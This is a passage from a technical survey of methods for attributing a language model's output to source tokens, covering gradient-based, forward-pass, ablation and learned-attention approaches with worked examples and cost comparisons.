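We can measure what an embedding or an internal component contributes by sending it alone through a network whose other values stay fixed, but this takes a separate forward pass for each of the model's many components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) works backward from the target token instead. Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, whose dot product with the model's final internal vector gives that token's logit. LTP carries the target's unembedding vector back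 through the fixed network, then takes the dot product of the result with each source token's embedding to get that token's score. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every source token and every component.

The calculation closely resembles the gradient version of AttnLRP. It uses the same kind of ratio for activation functions and takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP, so its scores don't add up exactly either. The main difference is how it divides credit within attention. AttnLRP's repeated halving gives half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, but these shares are a matter of choice, and LTP lets the user set any three weights that sum to 1.

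LTP's cost doesn't grow with the number of components, but each pass covers one starting vector or a sum of several. As with AttnLRP, we can start from many target tokens at once if we only need the total across them.

### DeltaTrace and secant slopes

The ratio f(x)/x in AttnLRP is the slope of a straight line from zero to the current input. Zero is a convenient reference point, but it isn't the value the model would compute if part of the prompt were missing. Liang and colleagues instead get their reference values from a second run of the model.

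DeltaTrace makes two forward passes over the same response. The first uses the original prompt. The second replaces each source token we want to explain with an end-of-sequence token and keeps the rest of the prompt and the response the same. Let F₁ and F₀ be the response's log-probabilities in the first and second passes. A single backward pass then divides the difference, ΔF = F₁ − F₀, among the source tokens.

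At an activation function, ordinary back-propagation uses the tangent, the slope at the original input a₁. DeltaTrace uses the secant, the slope of the straight line between the values in the two runs:

(f(a₁) − f(a₀)) / (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose f(a) = a², and a is 0 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The tangent at 3 has a slope of 6, which predicts a change of 6 × 3 = 18. The secant has a slope of 3 and gives the true change of 9. If the two inputs are equal, DeltaTrace uses the ordinary derivative.

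Products need more care because both factors can change. Let P stand for the attention weights, V for the values and Y = PV for the output. The change in the output is

ΔY = P₀ΔV + ΔP V₀ + ΔP ΔV

The last term arises only because the weights and the values change together, and DeltaTrace gives half of it to each. This is the same as multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other factor over the two runs.

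For example, suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, and the value rises from 1 to 5. Their product rises from 0.2 to 3, a change of 2.8. Multiplying each factor's change by the other factor's average over the two runs attributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the value and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the weight, which sum to 2.8. Ordinary slopes at the original run would give 0.6 × 4 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.4.

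Softmax is where AttnLRP loses relevance, and DeltaTrace has an exact rule for it. In ordinary back-propagation, the slope for each attention score depends on its attention weight p. DeltaTrace replaces p with the logarithmic mean of the two runs,

(p₁ − p₀) / (log p₁ − log p₀)

and rescales these means to sum to 1 where the ordinary rule takes a weighted average over all positions. For a weight that rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the logarithmic mean is 0.43. The same rule covers the final softmax over the vocabulary, so DeltaTrace can start from log-probabilities and still account for the whole difference.

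The table compares the slopes that the three calculations use. The subscript 1 refers to the original run and 0 to the masked run.

| Operation | Ordinary back-propagation | AttnLRP | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation f(a) | f′(a₁) | f(a₁) / a₁ | (f(a₁) − f(a₀)) / (a₁ − a₀) |
| Product uv, slope for u | v₁ | v₁ / 2 | (v₀ + v₁) / 2 |
| Normalization | Full derivative | Constant divisor | Exact rule for both runs |
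| Softmax | Full derivative | Full derivative | Exact rule for both runs |

If every value in the masked run were zero, DeltaTrace's first two rules would match AttnLRP's for activation functions that output zero when their input is zero, such as SiLU.

### Why the scores add up

For each number in the network, define its contribution as its slope multiplied by its change between the two runs. At the top, F has a slope of 1, so its contribution is ΔF. DeltaTrace's rules express the change in each operation's output v exactly as a weighted sum of the changes in its inputs:

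Δv = D₁Δu₁ + D₂Δu₂ + …

If the output has slope m, the backward pass gives the inputs slopes mD₁, mD₂ and so on. Their contributions, mD₁Δu₁, mD₂Δu₂ and so on, add up to mΔv, the contribution of the output. When a number feeds into several later operations, its slope is the sum of the slopes from all of them. Each step preserves the total, so the contributions at the embeddings sum to ΔF.

A source token's score is the dot product of its slopes with the difference between its real embedding and the end-of-sequence embedding. If masking the prompt lowers the response's log-probability by 9, the scores sum to 9, apart from rounding. With integrated gradients, the sum only approaches 9 as the number of points on the path grows. The response tokens are the same in both runs, so they score zero, even though their internal vectors may carry much of the prompt's influence.

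The proof guarantees the total, but the individual shares depend on a convention. Suppose three inputs a, b and c all rise from 0 to 1, so their product does too. If the network computes (a × b) × c, the equal split gives c a share of ½ and the others ¼ each. If it computes a × (b × c), a gets the ½ instead. Integrated gradients would give each input ⅓. Deleting any one input would remove the entire product, so none of these shares predicts the effect of a single deletion. DeltaTrace's scores are better read as shares of the effect of masking all the chosen tokens together.

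Some recent models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, replace part of their attention with a recurrent memory that they update at every token. The order in which a method accounts for the changes matters there too, so Liang and colleagues run the backward calculation through each memory layer twice, the second time swapping the roles of the original and masked runs, and average the slopes. Each version accounts for the full change, so the average does too.

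### What DeltaTrace costs

DeltaTrace's three passes cover a complete response of any length. Attention arithmetic still grows with the square of the sequence length, but the extra memory grows only linearly. To get a separate row for each target token, we could reuse the two forward passes, but we would still need one backward pass per row.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with FlashTrace, the forward-pass method of Pan and colleagues, on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B. They timed each example three times, took the median and added up the 16 medians.

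| Method | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 11.40 seconds | 18.76 GB |
| FlashTrace, one tracing step | 12.16 seconds | 21.49 GB |

Both methods took roughly 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per example, so speed is not much of a reason to choose between them. Both memory figures include about 16 GB for the model itself. Excluding that, DeltaTrace used roughly half as much memory as FlashTrace, so the gap is more substantial than it looks.

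### Adding curvature

Second derivatives can also correct a tangent's estimate. In the a² example, gradient × input gives 18, and the second derivative is 2. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, and subtracting it gives the true change of 9. The correction is exact here because the second derivative of a² is constant.

Curvature helps less when a function has flattened out. Pramanik and colleagues, whose method HETA adds second derivatives to token attribution, give the example of log(1 + eˣ) when x is far below zero. At x = −5 the slope is only 0.0067, but the function rises by 0.69 as x goes to 0. The slope alone predicts a rise of 0.03. Adding the curvature at x = −5 increases the prediction to 0.12, about a sixth of the true change. HETA has this limitation because it measures curvature at the real input, not somewhere between the two inputs.

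HETA's score for a source token i and a single target token is

Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

where β and γ are both 0.5 by default. Sᵢ measures curvature, and Iᵢ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when we mask the source token. Mᵢ is a weight based on attention and the size of the value vectors, and it reflects how much information could flow from the source to the target. The masking term can detect an influence that both the slope and the curvature miss, so HETA's performance is not evidence for curvature alone.

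The full table of second derivatives is far too large to compute, with 16 trillion entries for 1,000 prompt tokens of 4,000 numbers each. HETA instead uses Hessian–vector products, which measure how the gradient changes as the embeddings move in a chosen direction. Software can compute one by differentiating twice, without building the table. For each source token, HETA moves only that token's embedding in random directions and adds up the absolute changes in that token's gradient.

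The curvature term has no sign, so it doesn't act as the correction that turned 18 into 9. It also omits the part of the table that describes how one token's slopes change when another token's embedding changes. The estimate therefore captures only interactions among the numbers within one token's embedding, although Pramanik and colleagues present second derivatives as a way to capture interactions.

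HETA also takes much more computation than the other methods. Before any approximation, each target token needs at least one Hessian–vector product for every source token. With 1,000 prompt tokens and 5,000 targets, that is at least five million products, each taking more computation than an ordinary gradient. One forward pass with a source token masked can give the probability changes for all the targets, but the curvature terms must be calculated separately for each target, so the total computation grows with the number of targets.

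By default, Pramanik and colleagues reduce the work by using a simplified version of the table, which they apply to overlapping windows of 512 tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B, they computed second derivatives only in the last six layers. They report running everything on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. That model's parameters alone would take 140 GB at the usual precision, so they presumably compressed the weights or moved part of the model off the GPU. These shortcuts reduce the work for each target, but the total still grows with the number of targets. They acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than simpler methods and is less efficient on long texts. On the data set they built to test HETA, they explained only the first token of each answer.

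## Tracing contributions from the forward pass instead of back-propagating

The forward pass also contains evidence of how information moved between tokens, because each layer of a transformer builds its output by adding vectors together. We can measure how much each source token contributed to these sums, instead of sending derivatives, relevance or secant slopes backward as Liang and colleagues do in DeltaTrace.

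### Splitting a layer's output

Every position in the text has an internal vector, which each layer updates in two steps. The attention step adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, adds a vector of its own:

vector after attention = x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

layer output = vector after attention + m

The residual term x is the position's vector from the layer below, carried over unchanged. The number a₁ is the attention weight the position gives to source token 1, and v₁ is that token's transformed value vector, which is its internal vector multiplied by two learned matrices. Each attention head has its own weights and value vectors, so a layer with 32 heads adds 32 such terms for every source token. The feed-forward term is m.

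This split treats the attention weights and the divisors in the normalization layers as constants, so it gives a token no credit for directing attention to other tokens. Early relevance propagation has the same weakness. If "Capital" makes the model attend to "Peru", the split credits "Peru" with the whole contribution from that position.

### How much the vector shrinks

The simplest way to score a term is by its length, but a long vector may point in a direction that has little to do with the sum. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measure how much shorter the output vector y would be without the term z:

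proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

Here ‖y‖₁ is the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's numbers. Suppose y = (4, 2), which has a length of 6, is the sum of three terms:

| Term z | Length of z | y without z | Length of y without z | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (3, 1) | 4 | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| "Peru" (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 33% |
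| "of" (−1, 1) | 2 | (5, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0% |

"Peru" and "of" contribute vectors of the same length, but only Peru's points in roughly the same direction as the output. Dividing each score by the total proximity turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

Ferrando and colleagues chose the L1 length because a few of the numbers in a transformer's vectors are often far larger than the rest. The L2 length squares every number, so these outliers would dominate it.

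The maximum in the formula replaces negative values with zero, so a source token that works against the output gets the same score as one that contributes nothing. A term in the same direction as the output also scores zero if it is at least twice as long as the output, which can happen when other terms cancel most of that term.

These shares describe one layer. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "Peru" also contains information from earlier words, so Ferrando and colleagues multiply the tables of shares across layers. They call the method ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions).

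For example, a two-layer network might predict "Lima" at the position of "is". In the upper layer, this position takes 0.6 of its output from itself and 0.4 from "Peru". In the lower layer, "is" takes 0.7 from itself and 0.3 from "Peru", while "Peru" takes 0.9 from itself and 0.1 from "Capital". The share for "Peru" is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. "Capital" gets 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and "is" gets the remaining 0.42.

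ALTI leaves out the feed-forward term, which doesn't move information between positions. It also leaves out the model's final output layer, so it explains the vector at a position rather than the probability of a particular token. If "Lima" and "Cusco" were both candidates for the next word, ALTI would give the same explanation for each. Gradient methods can give different explanations because they start from the target token's score.

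In deletion tests on small text classifiers, ALTI did better than every gradient method the researchers tried. It beat integrated gradients by an average of 58% on a measure of how far the predicted label's probability fell when they removed the top-scoring words. But they scored words by the L2 norm of integrated gradients, which drops the sign, so words that counted against the label could rank near the top, and removing those words would raise the label's probability.

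### Following routes through a language model

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, adapted the proximity score to models that generate text. They also score the feed-forward term, and they score each attention head separately. Their procedure starts from the final vector at one position, keeps the terms whose share exceeds a threshold such as 0.04, and repeats the step for each vector those terms came from. This produces a graph of the routes by which information reached the prediction.

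They tested the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads responsible by patching, which replaces internal values with those from a contrasting prompt and measures the effect on the output. The routes included most of the same heads. Finding the routes took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes because patching needs a new forward pass for every replacement.

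The routes also included heads that are active for almost any sentence. Patching doesn't detect these because they work the same way on the contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both techniques, also notes that the routes tend to contain more generic components.

A high score can reflect a token's general role in the network rather than its content. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that most layers pass the vector for the first period in a text along almost unchanged, and that it plays much the same role for later tokens as the marker at the start of the text. A high score for that period is therefore weak evidence that the sentence before it mattered.

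### Adding the attention weights first

Under teacher forcing, one forward pass gives the terms for every target token. The heavy computation comes afterward, because scoring each target separately requires a vector of thousands of numbers for every pair of target and source tokens, in every head and layer. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues released in February 2026 and presented at ICML that year, avoids this by scoring a whole span of target tokens together.

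The method depends on the fact that a source token's transformed value vector v is the same whichever position attends to it. Only the attention weight changes. If three target tokens give the source weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, its total contribution to them is

0.2v + 0.1v + 0.3v = (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)v = 0.6v

If v has 4,096 numbers, the left side takes 12,288 multiplications, while the right side takes two additions and 4,096 multiplications. For a span of 5,000 targets, the right side takes 4,999 additions and still only 4,096 multiplications per source token, instead of about 20 million multiplications.

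FlashTrace also adds up the targets' own vectors, their residual terms, and their feed-forward terms. It then applies the proximity formula to the totals, which measures how much shorter the summed target vector would be without the source token's summed contribution. It converts the scores in each layer to shares, then adds the shares over all heads and layers to get one score per source token.

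FlashTrace adds the layers' scores, whereas ALTI multiplies their tables, so a single FlashTrace pass counts only what the target positions take directly from each source position. If the model first copies information about "Peru" to a comma, and the targets get it from there, FlashTrace credits the comma. It can trace influence further back by repeating the calculation with the reasoning tokens as a new, weighted span.

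### The true cost of a span

In the abstract, Pan and colleagues describe the cost as growing linearly with the length of the text. The appendix gives a fuller formula for each tracing step, or hop:

O(L · N · (M + D))

Here L is the number of layers, and D is the number of entries in each vector. N is the combined length of the prompt and response, although elsewhere it is the length of the prompt alone. O(…) describes how the work grows, ignoring constant factors.

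Adding the attention weights takes M · N operations per layer, one for each pair of target and source tokens. Scaling and comparing the vectors takes N · D. Scoring the targets one at a time would take M · N · D, because each pair would need its own vector. With a 1,000-token prompt, a 5,000-token response and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the three products are:

| Step | Product | Size |
|---|---|---|
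| Adding attention weights | M · N | 30 million |
| Scaling and comparing vectors | N · D | 25 million |
| Scoring each target separately | M · N · D | 123 billion |

The M · N term is at least as large as the N · D term here, and it grows with the square of the response length because a longer response increases both M and N. It still takes little compute. In each head of the example model, the forward pass does about 500 operations per pair of tokens to compute an attention weight from two lists of 128 numbers and apply it to a third list. Adding that weight to a running total takes one more operation.

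The formula also leaves out the forward pass and turning each source token's internal vector into v. These take far more arithmetic than the steps in the formula, but the amount doesn't depend on how many response tokens we explain.

### What the 130-fold speedup compares

Pan and colleagues report that, for a span of 5,000 generated tokens and an input of 100 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on their five-GPU machine, while Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes. In their plain-language summary, they describe FlashTrace as over 130 times faster than previous methods, based on running Information Flow Routes separately for each target token, at almost half a second per token. This comparison doesn't show that FlashTrace is faster than a joint backward pass, which can also cover the whole span at once. In timings by Liang and colleagues, DeltaTrace's joint calculation was slightly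 faster than FlashTrace.

Some of the 38 minutes is probably due to the software rather than the method. For a model with 36 layers and 32 heads, computing a separate vector for every pair takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, about as many as one joint backward pass. Simple operations on long vectors run more slowly on a GPU than matrix multiplication, but not slowly enough to explain 38 minutes. The program may spend most of that time moving data or recomputing the same value vectors for each target. A better implementation of the token-by-token method could narrow the gap considerably.

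The advantage also shrinks when there are few target tokens. Pan and colleagues timed three methods on long-context versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions with short answers:

| Context length | AttnLRP | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.19 seconds | 5.10 seconds | 3.58 seconds |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.63 seconds | 12.71 seconds | 9.12 seconds |

FlashTrace was only 1.4 times as fast as Information Flow Routes here, and AttnLRP, which uses a modified backward pass, took less than a third as long as FlashTrace. The paper's general procedure for AttnLRP was to run it for each answer token and average the results, so a joint pass might have been even faster. FlashTrace's times include one extra hop through the model's reasoning, which the other two methods don't include.

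### Memory, cancellation and causation

FlashTrace needs the attention weights from every layer, so it has to either store them all or recompute them, which saves memory but takes longer. The rest of its working memory is small and doesn't grow with the length of the span.

The accompanying software, *FlashTrace*, offers both options and lets users select the part of the response to explain. It works with Llama and Qwen models, but other architectures may need new code because the software has to find the value and output matrices inside each layer.

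Explaining the span as a whole also changes the scores. With gradient × input, one joint pass gives exactly the sum of the separate maps, but the proximity formula contains absolute values and a maximum, so adding the vectors before scoring can give a different result from adding the separate scores. Suppose two target positions have output vectors (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and a source token contributes (1, 0) to each. Scored separately, the source token gets 1 for the first target and 0 for the second, a total of 1. For the span, the summed output vector is (0, 2) and the summed contribution is (2, 0). Subtracting the contribution leaves (−2, 2), which is longer than (0, 2), so the source token scores 0.

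Pan and colleagues acknowledge that target vectors can cancel in this way, though they did not see it harm their results. They also note that when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, none may rank near the top, and that formatting and connecting words can receive more credit than their meaning warrants. In such cases, they advise treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

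Pan and colleagues present token attribution as a way to find causally important tokens, but the proximity score doesn't measure a causal effect directly. The formula removes a term from a vector and measures the vector's length, without running the rest of the network on the changed vector. Later layers might compensate for the loss, or the removed term might not have affected the next word. Ferrando and Voita consider it an advantage that their method avoids such compensation, which can distort patching results. But someone who wants to know what would happen without a passage needs to include the compensation, because it would occur if the passage were missing.

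### Reading the model's intermediate predictions

*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method, Token Distribution Dynamics, for getting scores from one forward pass. A language model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, although text generation uses only the last prediction. The method tracks how the target token's probability changes from one position to the next.

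Let rᵢ be the target's probability minus an alternative token's probability after the first i prompt tokens. The forward version of the method gives token i a score of

rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁

and gives the first token r₁. The scores add up exactly to the model's final preference for the target, because all the intermediate values cancel.

Feng and colleagues use the prompt "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really" to illustrate a weakness, with "like" as the target and "hate" as the alternative. Neither word is a plausible continuation after "fantastic", so the difference between their probabilities is close to zero. Suppose the difference is 0.02 after "I" and 0.40 after "really". If each word's score is the change in this difference, "really" would score 0.38 and "fantastic" almost nothing, even though "fantastic" is the reason the model prefers "like".

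The backward version avoids this problem by starting with "really" alone and adding the earlier words one at a time, measuring the preference at the end of the prompt each time. This takes one run per prompt token. On Llama 2-7B, the forward version took 0.14 seconds per example, the backward version 0.91, and the contrastive gradients of Yin and Neubig 0.60. The prompts were single short sentences, so the backward version would take far longer on a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

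The forward version also did better than the contrastive gradients in a deletion test on 11 sets of grammar examples, where a lower result is better. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring tokens from the prompts, the target's probability relative to the alternative averaged 52.7% with the forward version's scores and 57.2% with contrastive gradient × input.

One forward pass over a finished response would give the forward version's scores for every target token, since the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. But those scores would mean little for long responses. If a target came 3,000 tokens after a prompt word, the word's score would depend on how much it changed the target's chance of coming immediately after that word, not at the target's actual position.

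## Removing text and learning from attention weights

Gradients, relevance scores and forward-pass contributions all estimate how much each piece of source text affects the response. We can also measure this effect directly by removing a piece and running the model again over the same response. Each of these ablations fills a whole column of the attribution matrix, so the number of runs depends on how many pieces we remove, not on the length of the response.

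### Leaving out one source at a time

The simplest version removes each source in turn, where a source can be a token, a sentence or a whole document. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a source s as

score(s) = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without s)

If removing a paragraph lowers the response's log-probability from −4 to −9, the paragraph scores 5. Scoring all d sources in a context takes d + 1 forward passes, one with the full context and one with each source removed.

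The result depends on whether a method deletes the text or leaves it in place and stops the model from attending to it. Deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

Leave-one-out also gives repeated evidence scores near zero, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend deleting duplicates first.

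### Making leave-one-out faster

AttriBoT combines several ways to reduce the computation. The first reuses stored results for the text before the removed source. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the computation about 1.6 times faster. The theoretical figure excludes the response, which the model must rescore in every run, so with a 1,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token response the saving is only about 8%.

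A second technique removes paragraphs one at a time, shortens the context to the highest-scoring ones, and then removes the remaining sentences one at a time. Suppose a context has 40 sentences in 10 equal paragraphs and we keep two paragraphs. This takes 10 runs on nearly the full text and eight on less than a fifth of it. Removing each of the 40 sentences separately from the full context would take 3.75 times as much computation. The shortcut works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

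The third technique uses a smaller model to score the large model's response. On the same questions, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The small model can also produce a shortlist for the large one to rescore. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten contained 85% of the sources with unusually high scores.

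Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and attributing a response took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Small models from a different family, such as Mistral 7B used in place of Llama 70B, were somewhat less accurate. All the tests used questions about documents, where a few sentences usually contain the answer. Discarding most of the context would be riskier for a summary, which may draw on many paragraphs.

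### Estimating every removal from a few calls

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with the prompt. They give each token a dial that runs from 0, where the token is fully present, to 1, where attention ignores it. If gᵢ is the slope of the target score F for token i's dial and H is the table of second derivatives, then

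F(token i removed) = F(full prompt) + gᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢ + …

One backward pass gives the slopes for all the tokens. To estimate the curvature terms, we can turn all the dials together by random amounts r and compute how the gradient changes, which gives the product Hr. Multiplying the entry of Hr for token i by rᵢ gives Hᵢᵢ plus cross terms that average to zero, much as in the random-sign method for gradient norms. HETA instead needs a separate product for each token. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers and continue to higher-order terms.

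The estimates are noisy for tokens that interact strongly with other tokens. If the total size of the interactions is limited, only a few tokens can be like this, and the method measures those directly by removing them. The number of calls needed for an error of about ε grows as √log(1/ε) / ε. At ε = 0.01 this is about 215 times a constant, so the method is useful mainly for long prompts. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this rate.

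The guarantee requires stability, which means the higher-order terms shrink quickly. The paper's measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, but the model is small and the test was a simple retrieval task. Each call also differentiates one target score, so unlike ordinary ablation, the procedure would have to be run M times to score M target tokens separately.

### Fitting a formula to random ablations

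ContextCite removes many sources at once. In each run it drops every source with a probability of one half, and it then fits a linear formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the statement we want to explain, and vᵢ is 1 if source i was present in that run and 0 if not. The fitted weight wᵢ is source i's score. A formula like this, which approximates the model's behavior on one example, is called a surrogate model.

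In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit weights for 98 sentences from only 32 runs. Normally, 32 measurements can't determine 98 unknowns, but a statement usually depends on only a few sources. The researchers therefore use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. The number of runs required grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

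The same 32 runs cover every statement in the response, since each run gives the probabilities of all the response's tokens. With the 1,000-token prompt and 5,000-token response, they would take about 28 seconds on the imaginary processor, compared with 47 minutes for separate backward passes. But a prompt of that length might have only 40 sentences, and 40 runs would directly measure the effect of removing each one. The surrogate saves more runs when there are hundreds of sources.

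Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as requiring 32 times more compute than generating the response. This is a reasonable estimate of the arithmetic, but the difference in time is probably smaller because a GPU can score all the positions of a finished response in parallel.

Random removal also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out. Suppose the target score is 1 if at least one of two matching passages is present and 0 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of zero. Random removal drops both in a quarter of the runs, so the best linear fit gives each a weight of ½. With five copies, the weight falls to 1/16 because all five are rarely missing together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fail in such cases and suggest holding back a few runs to check its predictions.

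Using individual words as sources is harder than using sentences, because a statement may depend on many words, and words depend on one another more than sentences do. Word-level scores needed more runs and predicted the effects of ablations less accurately.

Not all software takes advantage of the shared runs. According to Captum's documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*, the library scores every response token when it removes one feature at a time. With LIME and KernelSHAP, which also fit linear formulas to random ablations, it scores only the response as a whole, even though the runs contain enough information to score each token too. Captum can also score the response in one pass instead of token by token.

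### Replacing text with plausible alternatives

A prompt with half its sentences missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the measured effect could come from the prompt being unfamiliar rather than from losing what those sentences said. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces tokens instead of deleting them, using RoBERTa, a smaller language model that fills in gaps.

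ReAGent starts with random scores for the context tokens. At each step, it replaces a random 30% of the tokens and measures how far the target token's probability falls. A large fall raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others. ReAGent stops when the target is still among the model's three most probable tokens after it replaces the lowest-scoring 70% of the context.

This took 108 to 364 steps on average, depending on the model, while replacing tokens with random vocabulary entries took thousands. The prompts had only about 35 to 50 tokens, and Zhao and Shan averaged the results over three runs for each target.

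Unlike the other ablation methods, ReAGent needs more forward passes as the response gets longer, because it repeats the loop for every target token. At 250 steps each, 5,000 targets would take 1.25 million forward passes even with a single run. Altering only the prompt could avoid this repetition, because each altered version could rescore the whole response, and the score updates for all the targets could share the same runs.

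### From paragraphs to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which starts with large units such as sentences and divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. It resembles AttriBoT's paragraph method but keeps the less important sentences in the context as whole units. The word scores therefore describe the original prompt rather than a shortened one, though each run processes more text.

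At each level, MExGen can use leave-one-out or one of two more elaborate methods. One of these, C-LIME, removes only a few units in each run and fits a linear formula to the results. It takes about five or ten runs per unit, compared with one for leave-one-out.

C-LIME's extra runs brought only a small improvement over leave-one-out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. For Llama-3-8B on questions about short passages, the area under the resulting curve was 56.4 with C-LIME and 54.9 with leave-one-out. It was 38.5 with PartitionSHAP, an existing method that used at least as many runs.

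### Explaining a model behind an API

Companies often offer their models only through an API that returns outputs but not gradients or attention weights. Ablation can still work, depending on what the API returns.

| Method | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out or ContextCite | The probabilities of the tokens in a fixed response |
| ReAGent | The target token's probability and the most probable next tokens |
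| MExGen with text comparison | A new response to each altered prompt |
| Scoring with a different, open model | Only the original response |

With text comparison, MExGen measures how similar each new response is to the original. This removes a major advantage of ablation, because the model has to generate each response in full, token by token. The comparison also gives a single score for the whole response, without separate scores for its tokens.

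The rankings also depend on which measure is used. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings based on log-probabilities with rankings based on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, the correlation was 0.58 for summaries from one model and 0.47 for answers from another. They recommend log-probabilities where available. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought the BERTScore version explained the summaries better, by 57% to 35%, but people can't see which words a model actually used.

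We could also ask the model to rank the parts of the prompt by how much they mattered. For summaries by Granite-3.3-8B, the model's own ranking scored 9.5 on the removal test, while MExGen's scored about 19. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, and on one set of news articles the model's own ranking matched the leave-one-out version of MExGen.

The method in the last row of the table requires the least access to the model that wrote the text, but its results must be taken most on trust. *Tokengeist* uses open models to analyze conversations that GPT-4.1 produced through an API. Its attribution methods ranked in the same order whether or not the open model had written the text. That supports using another model to compare methods or trace where information came from, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 relied on the same passages as the open model. AttriBoT's high correlations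 came from models in the same family, and a closed model's family may not include an open one.

### Why averaged attention is unreliable

Attention weights are an appealing alternative to repeated runs because the model already computes them. The usual baseline averages the attention weights from the target tokens to each source across all heads and layers.

How well this works varies by model. In the ContextCite experiments, averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Liu and colleagues sum the weights instead of averaging them, and found that attention recovered the important sources about 10 points better on Qwen 72B than on Llama 70B.

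An average treats every head as equally informative, though heads have different functions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this by asking Phi-3.5-mini about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances mentioned in the answer. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated parts of the match report. If most heads are like the ones in layers 6 and 25, the average can hide the useful signal.

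### AT2: learning which heads to trust

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry released in April 2025, learns a coefficient for each head. For a span of M target tokens, it first computes how much attention head h in layer ℓ gives to source s:

Aₗₕ(s) = (1/M) × (sum of the weights from every target token to every token in s)

The source's score is then

score(s) = sum over all layers and heads of θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(s)

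where θₗₕ is the learned coefficient. A model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,152 coefficients.

Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives "Peru" a weight of 0.3 and "of" a weight of 0.05, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Averaging the heads ranks "of" first, because its average is 0.325 and that of "Peru" is 0.2. If training gives the heads coefficients of 2 and 0.1, "Peru" scores 0.61 and "of" scores 0.16.

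Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from ablations. For each training example, they mask each source token with probability one half and record the probability of a sentence in the response. AT2 predicts the result by summing the scores of the remaining tokens. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging, and adjusts them to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the actual log-odds.

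Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so an AT2 score has no natural unit. A source with a score of 0.6 should matter more than one with 0.3, but removing it won't necessarily lower the log-probability by 0.6.

Once trained, AT2 could produce the full attribution matrix with little extra computation. Its formula averages over the target tokens, so skipping the average gives a separate row for each token without any backward passes. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on whole sentences as targets, so the accuracy of single-token rows would need to be tested separately.

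### What AT2 costs

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs the same number to explain 2,000 responses at 32 runs each, so AT2 starts to save computation after roughly 2,000 responses from the same model. It takes many more responses to save computation compared with joint backward passes. If each of those takes one to one and a half times as long as a forward pass, roughly 43,000 to 64,000 of them would take as long as the training passes.

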